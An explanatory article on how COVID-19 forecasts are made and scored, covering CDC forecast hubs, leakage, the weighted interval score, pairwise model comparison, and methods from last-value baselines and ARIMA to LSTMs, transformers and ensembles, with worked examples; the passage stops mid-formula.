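# Deep neural networks versus simpler methods in COVID-19 forecasting, and how comparisons mislead

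## What is a COVID-19 forecast, and how is it scored?

A COVID-19 forecast is a numerical prediction, made on a known date, of the cases, hospital admissions or deaths that health authorities will report for a future day or week. Universities, companies, government agencies and a few private individuals began publishing such forecasts in March 2020. Hospitals have used them to plan extra staff, supplies and the timing of elective surgery, according to *Behind the Model*, an explainer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The methods range from repeating last week's number to deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable weights learned from past examples. Many papers report that a deep network beat the alternatives. The value of such a result depends on what the forecasters had to predict, what they could have known at the time, and how their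 errors were measured.

A forecast is an unconditional prediction, so anyone can compare it with the reported count a few weeks later. Scenario models instead explore what would happen under stated assumptions, often months ahead, and if those assumptions never come true, there is nothing to check the results against.

### Hospital admissions in one state

CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* is a public repository of forecasts in a common format. For example, teams that contribute to it have until 11 pm Eastern time on Wednesday 14 October 2026 to submit that week's forecasts for Texas. The newest count they can see covers the week that ended on Saturday 10 October. Each team predicts the number of patients with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 that Texas hospitals will admit in the weeks ending 17, 24 and 31 October and 7 November.

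The forecast origin is the date on which a team makes its forecast, and the horizon is the time between that date and the date the forecast is for. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) instead places the origin at the last known data point. In disease surveillance these dates can be days apart, and the date of the forecast determines which data a team may use.

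Horizon labels can also mislead. The four Texan weeks are one to four weeks after the last complete week, but CDC numbers them 0 to 3 because it counts from the Saturday after the deadline. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from an earlier hub. Every forecast submitted between Tuesday 6 and Monday 12 October 2020 had the same "1 week ahead" target, deaths in the week ending 17 October. A team that submitted on the Monday could therefore have had six more days of data than one that submitted on the Tuesday.

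For each week, a team submits 23 quantiles of its predictive distribution, at the levels 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, then every 0.05 up to 0.95, then 0.975 and 0.99. If the 0.9 quantile for Texas is 300, the team gives a 90% chance that Texas will have at most 300 admissions. The 0.5 quantile is the median. The other 22 form 11 central prediction intervals. For example, the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles bound the 50% interval, and the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles bound the 95% interval. A four-week forecast for Texas has 92 numbers, and a team that covers every state, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the whole country submits 4,876.

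CDC combines the submissions by taking their median. In October 2026, 12 groups contributed 13 forecasts of admissions. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) gave a combined national forecast of about 3,600 admissions for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% interval from 2,500 to 5,800. This interval is wide for a forecast of a week that ended ten days after the deadline.

Weekly admissions are an incident count, meaning new events in a period. A cumulative count is the running total since the start, which is easy to predict in relative terms. Suppose a state has recorded 100,000 admissions and adds 1,000 in a week when the forecaster expected 500. The error is 50% of the incident count but about 0.5% of the cumulative count. The European hub accepts only incident forecasts, according to its instructions, *Targets and horizons*.

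CDC prefers forecasts of hospital admissions to forecasts of deaths because deaths are rarer and because hospitals can prepare for a surge in admissions if they have warning. Deaths also trail infections, which may make them easier to predict than admissions or cases, so a method that forecasts deaths well may not forecast admissions or cases as well.

### What the forecaster could have known

On 14 October, the Texas count for the previous week was still provisional. The National Healthcare Safety Network, the federal system that collects the figures, releases preliminary data on Wednesdays and official data on Fridays, and even the official data may be incomplete. CDC described the 3,800 national admissions for the week ending 10 October as those "so far reported", and listed Texas among 31 states where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported.

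A data vintage is the version of a series as it stood on a given date. Any test of a forecast uses one vintage as the model's input and another as the truth. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of US deaths against the data as of 16 November 2021. They left out figures first published in the preceding two weeks, which might still change, and 11 observations where a correction by the authorities had made a week's death count negative.

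A test suffers from leakage if the model uses anything that nobody could have had at the forecast origin, such as the corrected version of last week's count. Hewamalage and colleagues mention a form that is harder to spot, in which researchers smooth or normalise a whole series before splitting it into training and test parts, so that values from the test period affect the model's inputs.

Forecast hubs guard against most of this by collecting predictions before the outcome occurs. The first American hub, which the Reich Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched with CDC in April 2020, gathered over 92 million individual predictions from 110 models in its first two years. It stopped accepting forecasts on 1 May 2024, and CDC now runs its own hub. Both follow much the same routine. The organisers set the targets and a weekly deadline, use software to check the format of each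 file, and publicly record when each forecast arrived. Later they score every model against the same data with the same formula.

A prospective test uses forecasts recorded before the outcome was known. A hub can prove when a forecast arrived, but it has less evidence of how the team made it. The first hub, for example, stored no model code. The procedure also relies partly on trusting the teams. Of the 3,555 submissions that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, teams had filed or changed 230 more than a day after the deadline. Each time, they declared that they were fixing a coding error and had used no newer data.

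In a retrospective test, researchers compute forecasts for dates that have already passed. Most papers on deep networks use this method. It lets a researcher run two models on identical data, or switch a single component on and off, and see what changes. A hub doesn't allow this, so if a neural network does well there, the reason may be the network itself or a team that cleaned its data carefully and watched the news. The drawback of a retrospective test is that the researcher already knows how the epidemic went, and has to reconstruct what was known at each forecast origin.

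Rolling-origin evaluation is the standard way to reconstruct forecasts from past data. The researcher picks an early date, called the origin, fits the model to the data available by then, and forecasts the next four weeks. The researcher then moves the origin forward a week, adds the new data to the training set, refits the model, and forecasts again, until the series runs out. The training set can keep growing (an expanding window) or drop its oldest week each time (a rolling window). Statistical packages usually refit classical models at every origin, whereas machine-learning practitioners more often feed new data into an already trained model and retrain it only occasionally. If a paper does not state its refitting schedule, readers cannot tell how often each model was refitted.

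The alternative, which takes less computation, is a single fixed origin, with one split between training and test data. For one series, this yields only one forecast per horizon, and the result depends on the phase of the epidemic at the split. For example, a model that always predicts an increase scores well if the test month is a surge.

### Errors of a single number

Many papers score only a point forecast, one number $\hat y_i$ for each observed value $y_i$. Three measures dominate, the mean absolute error (MAE), the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):

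$$\text{MAE}=\frac{|e_1|+\dots+|e_n|}{n} \qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{e_1^2+\dots+e_n^2}{n}} \qquad \text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\left(\frac{|e_1|}{y_1}+\dots+\frac{|e_n|}{y_n}\right)$$

Here $e_i=y_i-\hat y_i$ is the miss on observation $i$, and $n$ is the number of observations. MAE is the average size of the misses, measured in patients. RMSE is also measured in patients but gives large misses more weight. A model that is off by 10 in each of four weeks has an MAE and an RMSE of 10. A model that is exactly right in three weeks and off by 40 in the other has the same MAE but an RMSE of 20.

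Absolute and squared error also favour different forecasts. As Hewamalage and colleagues explain, the median of the predictive distribution minimises expected absolute error and the mean minimises expected squared error. Epidemic counts often have a long upper tail, which puts the mean above the median. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that train their own model on absolute error and every competitor on squared error, then compare them all by MAE, which favours their own model. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, since they also cite experiments in which different measures mostly agreed on the best method once the sample was large. Mismatches between the forecast and the measure are common. For instance, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) applies RMSE to predictive medians.

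MAPE divides each miss by the observed value, which makes large and small states look comparable. But a forecast of 8 admissions when 4 occur counts as a 100% error, while a forecast of 300 when 400 occur counts as 25%, even though it leaves 100 patients unplanned for. In a week with no admissions, the formula divides by zero. *Overlay_dx* (2026), a paper on automating forecast evaluation, recommends MAPE for data without zeros or extreme values, and a small state's COVID-19 series may well contain both.

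### Scoring the whole distribution

None of these measures accounts for a forecaster's uncertainty. A hospital told to expect "100 admissions, almost certainly between 90 and 110" will prepare differently from one told "100, but possibly 150". The hubs therefore score all 23 quantiles, using a method that Bracher, Ray and colleagues set out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020).

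It starts from a single interval. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper ends of the central $(1-\alpha)\times 100\%$ prediction interval of a forecast $F$, so that $\alpha=0.5$ for the 50% interval and $\alpha=0.1$ for the 90% interval. If the observed value is $y$, the interval score is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha(F,y)=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1(y<l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1(y>u)$$

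where $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term charges the forecaster for width. The other two charge for a miss, in proportion to its distance and more heavily the more confident the interval was. Lower is better.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ such intervals with the median $m$:

$$\text{WIS}(F,y)=\frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(w_0\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}(F,y)\right),\qquad w_0=\tfrac12,\quad w_k=\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}$$

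The hubs use $K=11$ intervals, with $\alpha_k$ equal to 0.02, 0.05, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The weight $\frac{\alpha_k}{2}$ cancels the factor $\frac{2}{\alpha_k}$ in the penalty for misses, so each interval adds $\frac{\alpha_k}{2}$ times its width, plus the distance by which the observation fell outside it.

As a simple example, a forecaster gives a median of 100, a 50% interval from 80 to 120 and a 90% interval from 60 to 150. The hospitals then report 140.

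- The median misses by 40, and half of that is 20.
- The 50% interval is 40 wide and the observation lies 20 above it, so $\text{IS}_{0.5}=40+4\times20=120$. Its weight is 0.25, which gives 30.
- The 90% interval is 90 wide and contains the observation, so $\text{IS}_{0.1}=90$. Its weight is 0.05, which gives 4.5.

The sum is 54.5, and dividing by $K+\tfrac12=2.5$ gives a WIS of 21.8 patients. Of this, 5.8 comes from the width of the intervals and 16 from predicting too few patients. If the forecaster had given only the number 100, the score would have been the absolute error, 40, so including the intervals nearly halved the penalty.

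A more confident forecaster might give the same median, with a 50% interval from 95 to 105 and a 90% interval from 90 to 110. With 140 admissions, this forecast scores 35.4. With 102 admissions, it does better than the cautious one, scoring 1.8 against 6.2. Over many weeks, forecasters score best by stating the right amount of uncertainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe.

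Averaging a loss over the individual quantiles gives the same score. For a quantile $q_\tau$ at level $\tau$, the loss is $2\{\mathbf 1(y\le q_\tau)-\tau\}(q_\tau-y)$. In the example, the losses for the quantiles 60, 80, 100, 120 and 150 are 8, 30, 40, 30 and 1, and their mean is 21.8. An early version of the preprint by Bracher and colleagues divided by $K+1$ and doubled the weight of the median, which broke this equivalence and would have given 24.8 here. They changed the formula, but the discrepancy is a reason to check which formula each paper uses before comparing raw scores.

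Some researchers prefer the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Bracher and colleagues construct a case where it ranks two forecasts differently from the WIS. Forecast F centres on 60 and is widely spread, forecast G centres on 80 and is tighter, and the outcome is 190, far above both. F has the better logarithmic score because its tail reaches a little further. G has the better (lower) WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles lie closer to the outcome. If the numbers were hospital beds, they argue, G would have been more useful, because a planner who prepared for its 95% quantile would have had 128 beds, against 118 under F. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, also consider hospital beds but lean towards the logarithmic score, since it penalises overconfidence more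 heavily and a hospital may prefer to err towards caution. The choice depends on how much harm an unexpectedly bad outcome would do. In practice, the forecast format favours the WIS, because 23 quantiles do not determine the probability of each exact count. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater measurements, calls WIS "the de facto standard" in the field.

Evaluators usually report coverage alongside WIS. Coverage is the share of observations that fell inside a given interval, and it should be close to 95% for a well-calibrated 95% interval. High coverage alone is weak evidence of a good forecast, because a forecaster can reach it with intervals too wide to be useful.

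### Comparing models that missed some weeks

A WIS can't be judged by itself, since a score of 21.8 would be very poor for a quiet week in Vermont but excellent for a January surge in Texas. The hubs therefore compare each model with a baseline, a simple reference forecast. They use a last-value baseline, whose median at every horizon equals the most recent observation and whose spread comes from the size of past week-to-week changes. Relative WIS is a model's WIS divided by that of the reference, so 0.8 means 20% less error than the reference and anything above 1 means more.

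The division is simple if every model forecast the same weeks. Teams join late, go on holiday or drop out, though, and someone who skipped the hard weeks will have a flattering average. The remedy is a tournament of pairs, which Bosse and colleagues spell out. For models $i$ and $j$, take only the set $A_{ij}$ of forecasts that both made, and compute

$$\theta_{ij}=\frac{\text{mean score of } i \text{ on } A_{ij}}{\text{mean score of } j \text{ on } A_{ij}},\qquad \theta_i=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\theta_{ij}\Big)^{1/M}$$

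where $M$ is the number of models. The second quantity is the geometric mean of all the ratios that involve model $i$. Dividing it by the baseline's own $\theta$ gives the relative WIS. Here is an invented case with two calm weeks and two weeks of surge:

| | Calm 1 | Calm 2 | Surge 1 | Surge 2 | Plain mean | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value baseline | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 1.00 |
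| Model A | 8 | 8 | 40 | 40 | 24 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 9 | 9 | – | – | 9 | 0.90 |

Pairwise comparison uses only the two weeks that both models forecast. On those weeks, model A does better, with a mean score of 8 to model B's 9, and B beats the baseline by only 10%. The plain mean wrongly puts B far ahead because it also includes weeks that only one of them forecast.

The procedure cannot show how B would have performed in a surge. The 0.90 is valid only if B would have kept its standing relative to the other models. If a team withdraws just when its model starts to perform badly, the score will make the model look better than it is. Evaluators limit this bias by requiring a minimum share of the forecasts. Bosse and colleagues advise comparing only models with at least half of the forecasts, and Cramer and colleagues included only models with eligible forecasts for at least 47 of 79 weeks.

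WIS also grows with the number of patients, so an average over states and weeks mostly reflects populous states in bad weeks, as does a ratio of two such averages. Cramer and colleagues excluded national forecasts from their averages for this reason. They typically excluded the territories too, because forecasts of zero or nearly zero deaths were often right there and would have improved the average score of any model that covered them. They also ranked the models on each prediction and rescaled the ranks from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, which gives small and large states equal weight.

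A relative WIS also means little unless you know the reference. *EpiFlow* divides by the score of ARIMA, a classical statistical model that predicts a series from its own past values and errors, so its relative WIS measures something different from the hubs' relative WIS. Significance tests do not make a doubtful comparison reliable either, since the usual ones assume independent errors. A model that misjudges one week tends to misjudge it in many states at once, and Bosse and colleagues warn that the resulting p-values can suggest differences that do not exist.

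### Why the series are hard to forecast

COVID-19 forecasting models have little data to learn from. CDC's weekly hospital admissions data start in August 2020 and have a gap from late April to the start of November 2024, when reporting was not mandatory. That leaves roughly 300 values per state. Neighbouring weeks are very similar, and a model needs separate waves to learn how waves rise and turn. There are far fewer waves than weekly values. Bracher and colleagues expected COVID-19 deaths to surprise forecasters more often than seasonal flu-like illness does, because flu has decades of historical data.

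The process being forecast also changes over time. People see rising numbers and stay at home, governments close or reopen schools, and a forecast that attracts enough attention can alter the behaviour it was meant to predict. A new variant may spread faster than anything in the training data. CDC notes that a model which explicitly accounts for the variant might then beat the combined forecast for a while, though it is hard to know in advance which model will do so. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if the test period contains no abrupt break, a retrospective test cannot show how badly a model would handle a future one, however the data are split.

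Almost every method depends most heavily on the latest value, which is also the least reliable. When a fifth or more of a state's hospitals have yet to report, an apparent fall in admissions may be a real decline or may only reflect late reports, and forecasters still have to submit their predictions by Wednesday night.

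## How do the competing methods turn past counts into a forecast?

The table shows invented weekly COVID-19 admissions for one state. A forecaster has these eight weeks of data and must predict admissions in weeks 9 to 12.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 120 | 100 | 110 | 140 | 180 | 230 | 270 | 300 |
| Change | – | −20 | +10 | +30 | +40 | +50 | +40 | +30 |

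Admissions are still rising in week 8, but the weekly increase has shrunk from 50 to 30. The wave may be about to peak, or the last two weeks may be noise.

### The last-value baseline

For this series, the baseline's median forecast is 300 in all four weeks. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the first American hub built the uncertainty band. The hub pooled the observed weekly changes with their negatives, which turns the seven changes here into 14 numbers between −50 and +50. Adding the quantiles of this pool to 300 gives an 80% interval of 260 to 340 for week 9. Every rise in the pool has a matching fall, so the median stays at the last value even though admissions have risen for six weeks in a row.

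For later weeks the method adds up several random changes. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* does this with 10,000 simulated paths. Each path starts at the last observed value $y_t$ and adds one change $\hat d_i$ per week, drawn from the pool with replacement:

$$f_h=y_t+\sum_{i=1}^{h}\hat d_i$$

In the example, the standard deviation of the forecast doubles from 34 patients in week 9 to 68 in week 12, because the spread of a sum of independent changes grows with the square root of their number. The 80% interval widens to about 210 to 390 patients. This interval can be too narrow in a surge, because real weekly changes are not independent and one large rise tends to follow another. It can also be too narrow when a surge follows a long quiet period, because it is based on all past weeks and most of their changes were small.

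### ARIMA

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. The method usually replaces the series with its week-to-week changes, a step called differencing, and predicts the next change from earlier changes and earlier forecast errors:

$$y'_t=c+\phi_1y'_{t-1}+\dots+\phi_py'_{t-p}+\theta_1e_{t-1}+\dots+\theta_qe_{t-q}+e_t$$

Here $y'_t$ is the series after $d$ rounds of differencing, $e_t$ is the error in week $t$, and $c$ is a constant. The label ARIMA($p,d,q$) gives the number of past changes, rounds of differencing and past errors in the equation. With $p=q=0$, $d=1$ and no constant, the model is a random walk, and its central forecast is the last value. The baseline is therefore closely related to the simplest ARIMA model.

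ARIMA(1,1,0) without a constant predicts that each change will be a fixed multiple $\phi_1$ of the one before. For the eight weeks above, the least-squares estimate of $\phi_1$ is 0.92. The last change was +30, so the model predicts further rises of 27, 25, 23 and 21, to 327, 353, 376 and 397 admissions.

Someone has to choose $p$, $d$ and $q$. In the traditional procedure, which Nau, in *Slides on ARIMA models*, teaches, the analyst studies how strongly the series correlates with its own past, fits the model that those correlations suggest, and checks whether the errors still contain a pattern. Software now automates the search. The function that R Documentation's *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series* describes tries up to five autoregressive and five moving-average terms by default, and returns the model with the best value of an information criterion. One such criterion is the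 Akaike information criterion (AIC), $2k-2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. A corrected version for short series, the AICc, adds

$$\frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations. With the seven changes in the example, the correction is 3 for a model with two parameters and 60 for one with five, so the criterion all but rules out the larger model. With 300 weeks of data, the correction for five parameters is only 0.2.

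The search for a model's order can cause leakage if it includes the test period. In *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*, Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026) forecast daily cases in Cyprus and avoided this by choosing the order again for each of their three test periods, using AIC on the training data alone.

### Exponential smoothing with a damped trend

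Exponential smoothing keeps two running estimates, a level $\ell_t$ and a weekly trend $b_t$, and updates both when a new count arrives:

$$\ell_t=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+\phi b_{t-1}),\qquad b_t=\beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1})+(1-\beta)\phi b_{t-1}$$

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t+(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,b_t$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both between 0 and 1, control how quickly the estimates react to new data. The damping parameter $\phi$ shrinks the trend a little more for each week ahead, so the forecast flattens out.

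Suppose that after week 7 the level is 270 and the trend 40, with $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and $\phi=0.8$. The forecast for week 8 is then $270+0.8\times40=302$ admissions. Hospitals report 300, so the new level is 301, halfway between the forecast and the reported count. The new trend is 31.5, halfway between the level's rise of 31 and the damped old trend of 32. The forecasts for weeks 9 to 12 are 326, 346, 362 and 375. A straight line with the same trend would reach 427 in week 12. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 1, these formulas would give the same forecasts as ARIMA(1,1,0), which is why the two methods give similar answers here.

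*Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) introduced the damped version because most methods then let any trend continue indefinitely. On 1,001 test series, it was more accurate than smoothing with a straight-line trend, particularly at long horizons. Damping suits a wave that is slowing because fewer people are left to infect, but it fails at the start of a wave, when each weekly increase is larger than the last. Forecasters can partly correct for this by modelling the logarithm of admissions, because steady percentage growth is a straight line on that scale.

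### Gradient boosting

A tree ensemble learns from a table in which each row pairs past values, called lags, with the value that followed them. With a single lag, the example series gives seven rows. The first pairs 120 with 100, the second pairs 100 with 110, and the last pairs 270 with 300. A real model would have more columns, such as earlier weeks, case counts or the time of year.

A decision tree splits the rows by yes-or-no questions about the inputs and predicts the average outcome within each final group, or leaf. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees. It starts from the average outcome, here 190. The best single split is at an input of 160, with an average error of −57.5 below it and +76.7 above it. The algorithm adds a fraction of each average error to the prediction. If the fraction is 0.3, the prediction becomes 173 below the split and 213 above it. The algorithm then fits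 the next tree to the remaining errors. Komodromos and colleagues used a version of gradient boosting called XGBoost.

After enough rounds, the model in the example reproduces all seven outcomes almost exactly. The input for the week 9 forecast is 300, which is higher than any input in the table. No split can lie above 270, so 300 lands in the same leaf as 270 in every tree. The forecast is therefore 300, the value that followed 270, and would still be 300 if the latest count were 3,000. Feeding each forecast back in as the next input gives 300 for all four weeks.

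Trees therefore cannot continue a trend beyond the range of their training data. A random forest, which averages its trees, can never predict more than the largest outcome it was trained on. A boosted model adds its trees together, so it can slightly exceed that limit when several inputs combine in a new way, but its predictions also stay constant outside the training range. Taking logarithms of the counts does not solve the problem, because it leaves their order unchanged.

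Differencing helps because a model that predicts the next change from the last one can add that change to any level. The last change was +30. The only earlier +30 came in week 4, before a rise of 40, so a fully fitted model predicts 340 for week 9. A change of +40 occurred twice, before changes of +50 and +30, which average 40, so the later forecasts keep rising by 40, to 380, 420 and 460. The same algorithm, given the same eight numbers, therefore predicts either no growth or the fastest growth of any method so far, depending on how the forecaster set up the table. The differenced model misses the slowdown because it has only one lag. A second lag would let it distinguish a rise of 30 that followed one of 10 from a rise of 30 that followed one of 40.

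With differencing, the limit applies to the weekly change instead of the count, so this model can't predict an increase of more than 50 in a week. Forecasters can also divide by the latest value and predict percentage growth. A state with 30 admissions and one with 3,000 then provide comparable examples. The limit still exists, but it applies to the growth rate.

### LSTMs

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997. It processes a series one step at a time and carries two lists of numbers forward, a memory $c_t$ and an output $h_t$. Three gates, each a list of numbers between 0 and 1, control what enters and leaves the memory:

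$$f_t=\sigma(W_fx_t+U_fh_{t-1}+b_f),\quad i_t=\sigma(W_ix_t+U_ih_{t-1}+b_i),\quad o_t=\sigma(W_ox_t+U_oh_{t-1}+b_o)$$

$$\tilde c_t=\tanh(W_cx_t+U_ch_{t-1}+b_c),\qquad c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the week's input, the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ contain the weights to be learned, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ maps it to one between −1 and 1.

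Suppose one entry of the memory is 0.6 after week 7. In week 8 the forget gate $f_t$ is 0.9, the input gate $i_t$ is 0.5 and the candidate value $\tilde c_t$ is 0.4, so the new memory is $0.9\times0.6+0.5\times0.4=0.74$. With an output gate $o_t$ of 0.8, the output is $0.8\times\tanh(0.74)\approx0.50$. A forget gate close to 1 preserves information for many weeks, for instance that a wave began two months ago. After the last week, a final layer multiplies the outputs by further weights to produce the four forecasts. To get a full distribution, researchers can give that layer 23 outputs per week and train it on the quantile loss that underlies the WIS.

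Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on past examples. Different starting weights lead to somewhat different forecasts.

LSTMs also have trouble beyond the training range. Every entry of $h_t$ lies between −1 and 1, so for any given set of weights, the final layer's output has an upper limit. Rescaling or differencing the inputs and outcomes helps for the same reason as with trees.

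### Transformers

A transformer compares all the weeks in its input with one another at once. It multiplies the data for each week by learned matrices to produce three vectors, a query, a key and a value. Stacking these vectors into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives the formula for attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ measures how well each week's query matches each week's key, and $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, if week 8 has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for weeks 8, 7 and 6, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value for each week were its change in admissions (30, 40 and 50), attention would return their weighted average, 34. A real transformer does this with longer vectors, several sets of matrices and several layers. Attention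 by itself does not account for the order of the weeks, so designers add information about each week's position.

A transformer can use data from week 1 directly, whereas an LSTM must carry that information through every later step. This advantage matters more for long inputs, and short-term epidemic forecasts often use short ones. Komodromos and colleagues gave their models 7, 14 or 21 days of history, and 14 days worked best with data from all countries.

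### Graph networks

The methods so far forecast each state from its own past. A graph network treats regions as points and links those that share a border or many travellers. In each layer, every region combines its own data with a weighted sum of its neighbours' data:

$$h_i^{\text{new}}=g\Big(W_1h_i+W_2\sum_jA_{ij}h_j\Big)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between regions $i$ and $j$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of learned weights, and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. If admissions rose by 60 in a neighbour with link strength 0.7 and fell by 10 in another with strength 0.3, the weighted sum is $0.7 \times 60 - 0.3 \times 10 = 39$. A second layer adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. Some models learn the links from the data by applying attention between regions instead of between weeks.

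Infections travel between regions, so this design is plausible for an epidemic. It helps only if the neighbours' data contain something the region's own data do not yet show. If a wave hits the whole area in the same week, they add little. Moretti, Cini and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting?*, replaced the attention between series in one prominent transformer with a simple layer. Errors barely changed on data about electricity use, weather and road traffic, and fell by about 7% on solar power. None of these series concerns disease, but the experiment shows why a paper that proposes a graph network should also test the same network without the graph.

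### Training on one series or on many

The forecasts for the example series don't include an LSTM because eight weeks of data are too few to determine its weights. The table below compares what a typical small version of each method must estimate.

| Method | Version | Fitted quantities |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(1,1,0) | No constant | 2 |
| Damped trend | Two starting values, three parameters, error variance | 6 |
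| Gradient boosting | 200 trees with 8 leaves each | 1,600 leaf values and 1,400 splits |
| LSTM | 32 memory entries, one input, four outputs | 4,484 |
| Transformer | Two layers, vectors of length 64 | About 100,000 |

Each state has about 300 weekly admission counts, which makes about 15,600 across the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico, though admissions in different states often rise and fall together. Comparing a model's size with the number of counts exaggerates the problem for large models. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and adding only a fraction of each tree's prediction all limit a model's flexibility. A network with more weights than data points can still forecast well, but it needs such limits, and the researcher has to choose them using the same few waves.

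Forecasters usually get more data by pooling series. Moretti and colleagues describe local, global and hybrid models using one function $\mathcal F$, which turns $x^i$, the recent past of series $i$, into a forecast. A local model $\mathcal F(x^i;\theta^i)$ has separate parameters for each series. A global model $\mathcal F(x^i;\theta)$ has one set of parameters fitted to all the series together, and can forecast a series that was not in its training data. A hybrid model $\mathcal F(x^i;\theta,\phi^i)$ shares most parameters and adds a few for each series. Forecasters usually fit ARIMA and exponential smoothing locally and train deep networks globally, but simple linear models can be global too.

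Komodromos and colleagues measured the effect of pooling data across countries. They trained XGBoost and a transformer on Cyprus alone and then on 46 European countries, including Cyprus. In the first test period, which began halfway through Cyprus's largest wave, pooling reduced the mean absolute error from 461 to 361 cases a day for XGBoost and from 487 to 370 for the transformer. Both models beat a last-value forecast, which had an error of 445, only when trained on the pooled data. Over 15 training runs on Cyprus alone, the transformer's error had a standard deviation of 109, compared with 9 for XGBoost. Pooling also reduced both models' errors in the other two test periods.

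Data from countries whose case counts correlated weakly with those of Cyprus improved the transformer's forecasts about as much as data from all the countries. Komodromos and colleagues suggest that these countries had waves of a similar shape at different times. The evidence comes from one small country and three fixed test periods, but it fits the idea that models need examples of whole waves.

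Pooling can also make forecasts worse if the series measure different things. Moretti and colleagues fitted a linear model to 21 weather measurements, with a mean squared error of 0.144 when each measurement had separate parameters and 0.174 when they shared them. Giving a transformer some separate parameters for each series lowered its error by 10% on electricity use but raised it by 6% on road traffic. Admissions series from different states at least measure the same thing. Pretrained forecasting models extend pooling by learning from many unrelated series.

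A global LSTM and a local ARIMA differ in both the type of model and the amount of data used to fit it. If the LSTM forecasts more accurately, researchers need to compare it with a global version of a simpler model to tell which difference was responsible.

### Two kinds of ensemble

Forecasters use "ensemble" both for many trees inside one model and for a combination of separate models. A random forest or a boosted model is a tree ensemble, which one team builds from one table of data and which counts as a single model. A multi-model ensemble combines complete forecasts, often from teams that use different data and methods. Its members may include a tree ensemble, an LSTM and several compartmental models, which simulate how people move between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered.

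The mathematics of averaging applies to multi-model ensembles and random forests because each model or tree makes its own forecast. It doesn't apply to boosting in the same way. Mattei and Garreau (2023) point out in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* that each boosted tree depends on the trees before it, so their order matters.

A hub can combine probabilistic forecasts by averaging the member models' values at each quantile level, so the ensemble's 0.9 quantile is the mean of the members' 0.9 quantiles. The main alternative, the linear pool, averages the members' probabilities, as if one member were right but nobody knew which.

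*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between averaging quantiles and linear pooling with two bell curves, one with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 and the other with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. Averaging the quantiles gives a single bell curve with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5. The linear pool has the same mean, but it has two humps and a standard deviation of about 12.7 because it keeps the disagreement between the models. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* argues that the choice should depend on whether that disagreement is meaningful or resembles sampling error. Shandross and colleagues say that a simple linear pool tends to give intervals that are too wide in short-term disease forecasts.

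### Why averaging helps

Suppose the hospitals in the example report 330 admissions in week 9. The four methods with numerical forecasts did as follows, with the differenced version of gradient boosting:

| | Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 300 | 30 | 900 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) | 327 | 3 | 9 |
| Damped trend | 326 | 4 | 16 |
| Gradient boosting | 340 | 10 | 100 |
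| Average over the four | – | 11.75 | 256.25 |
| Forecast from their mean | 323.25 | 6.75 | 45.56 |

The mean forecast has a smaller error than the members have on average. This is no accident. A loss function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, which is true of both absolute and squared error. For any convex loss $L$ and any forecasts $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_K$,

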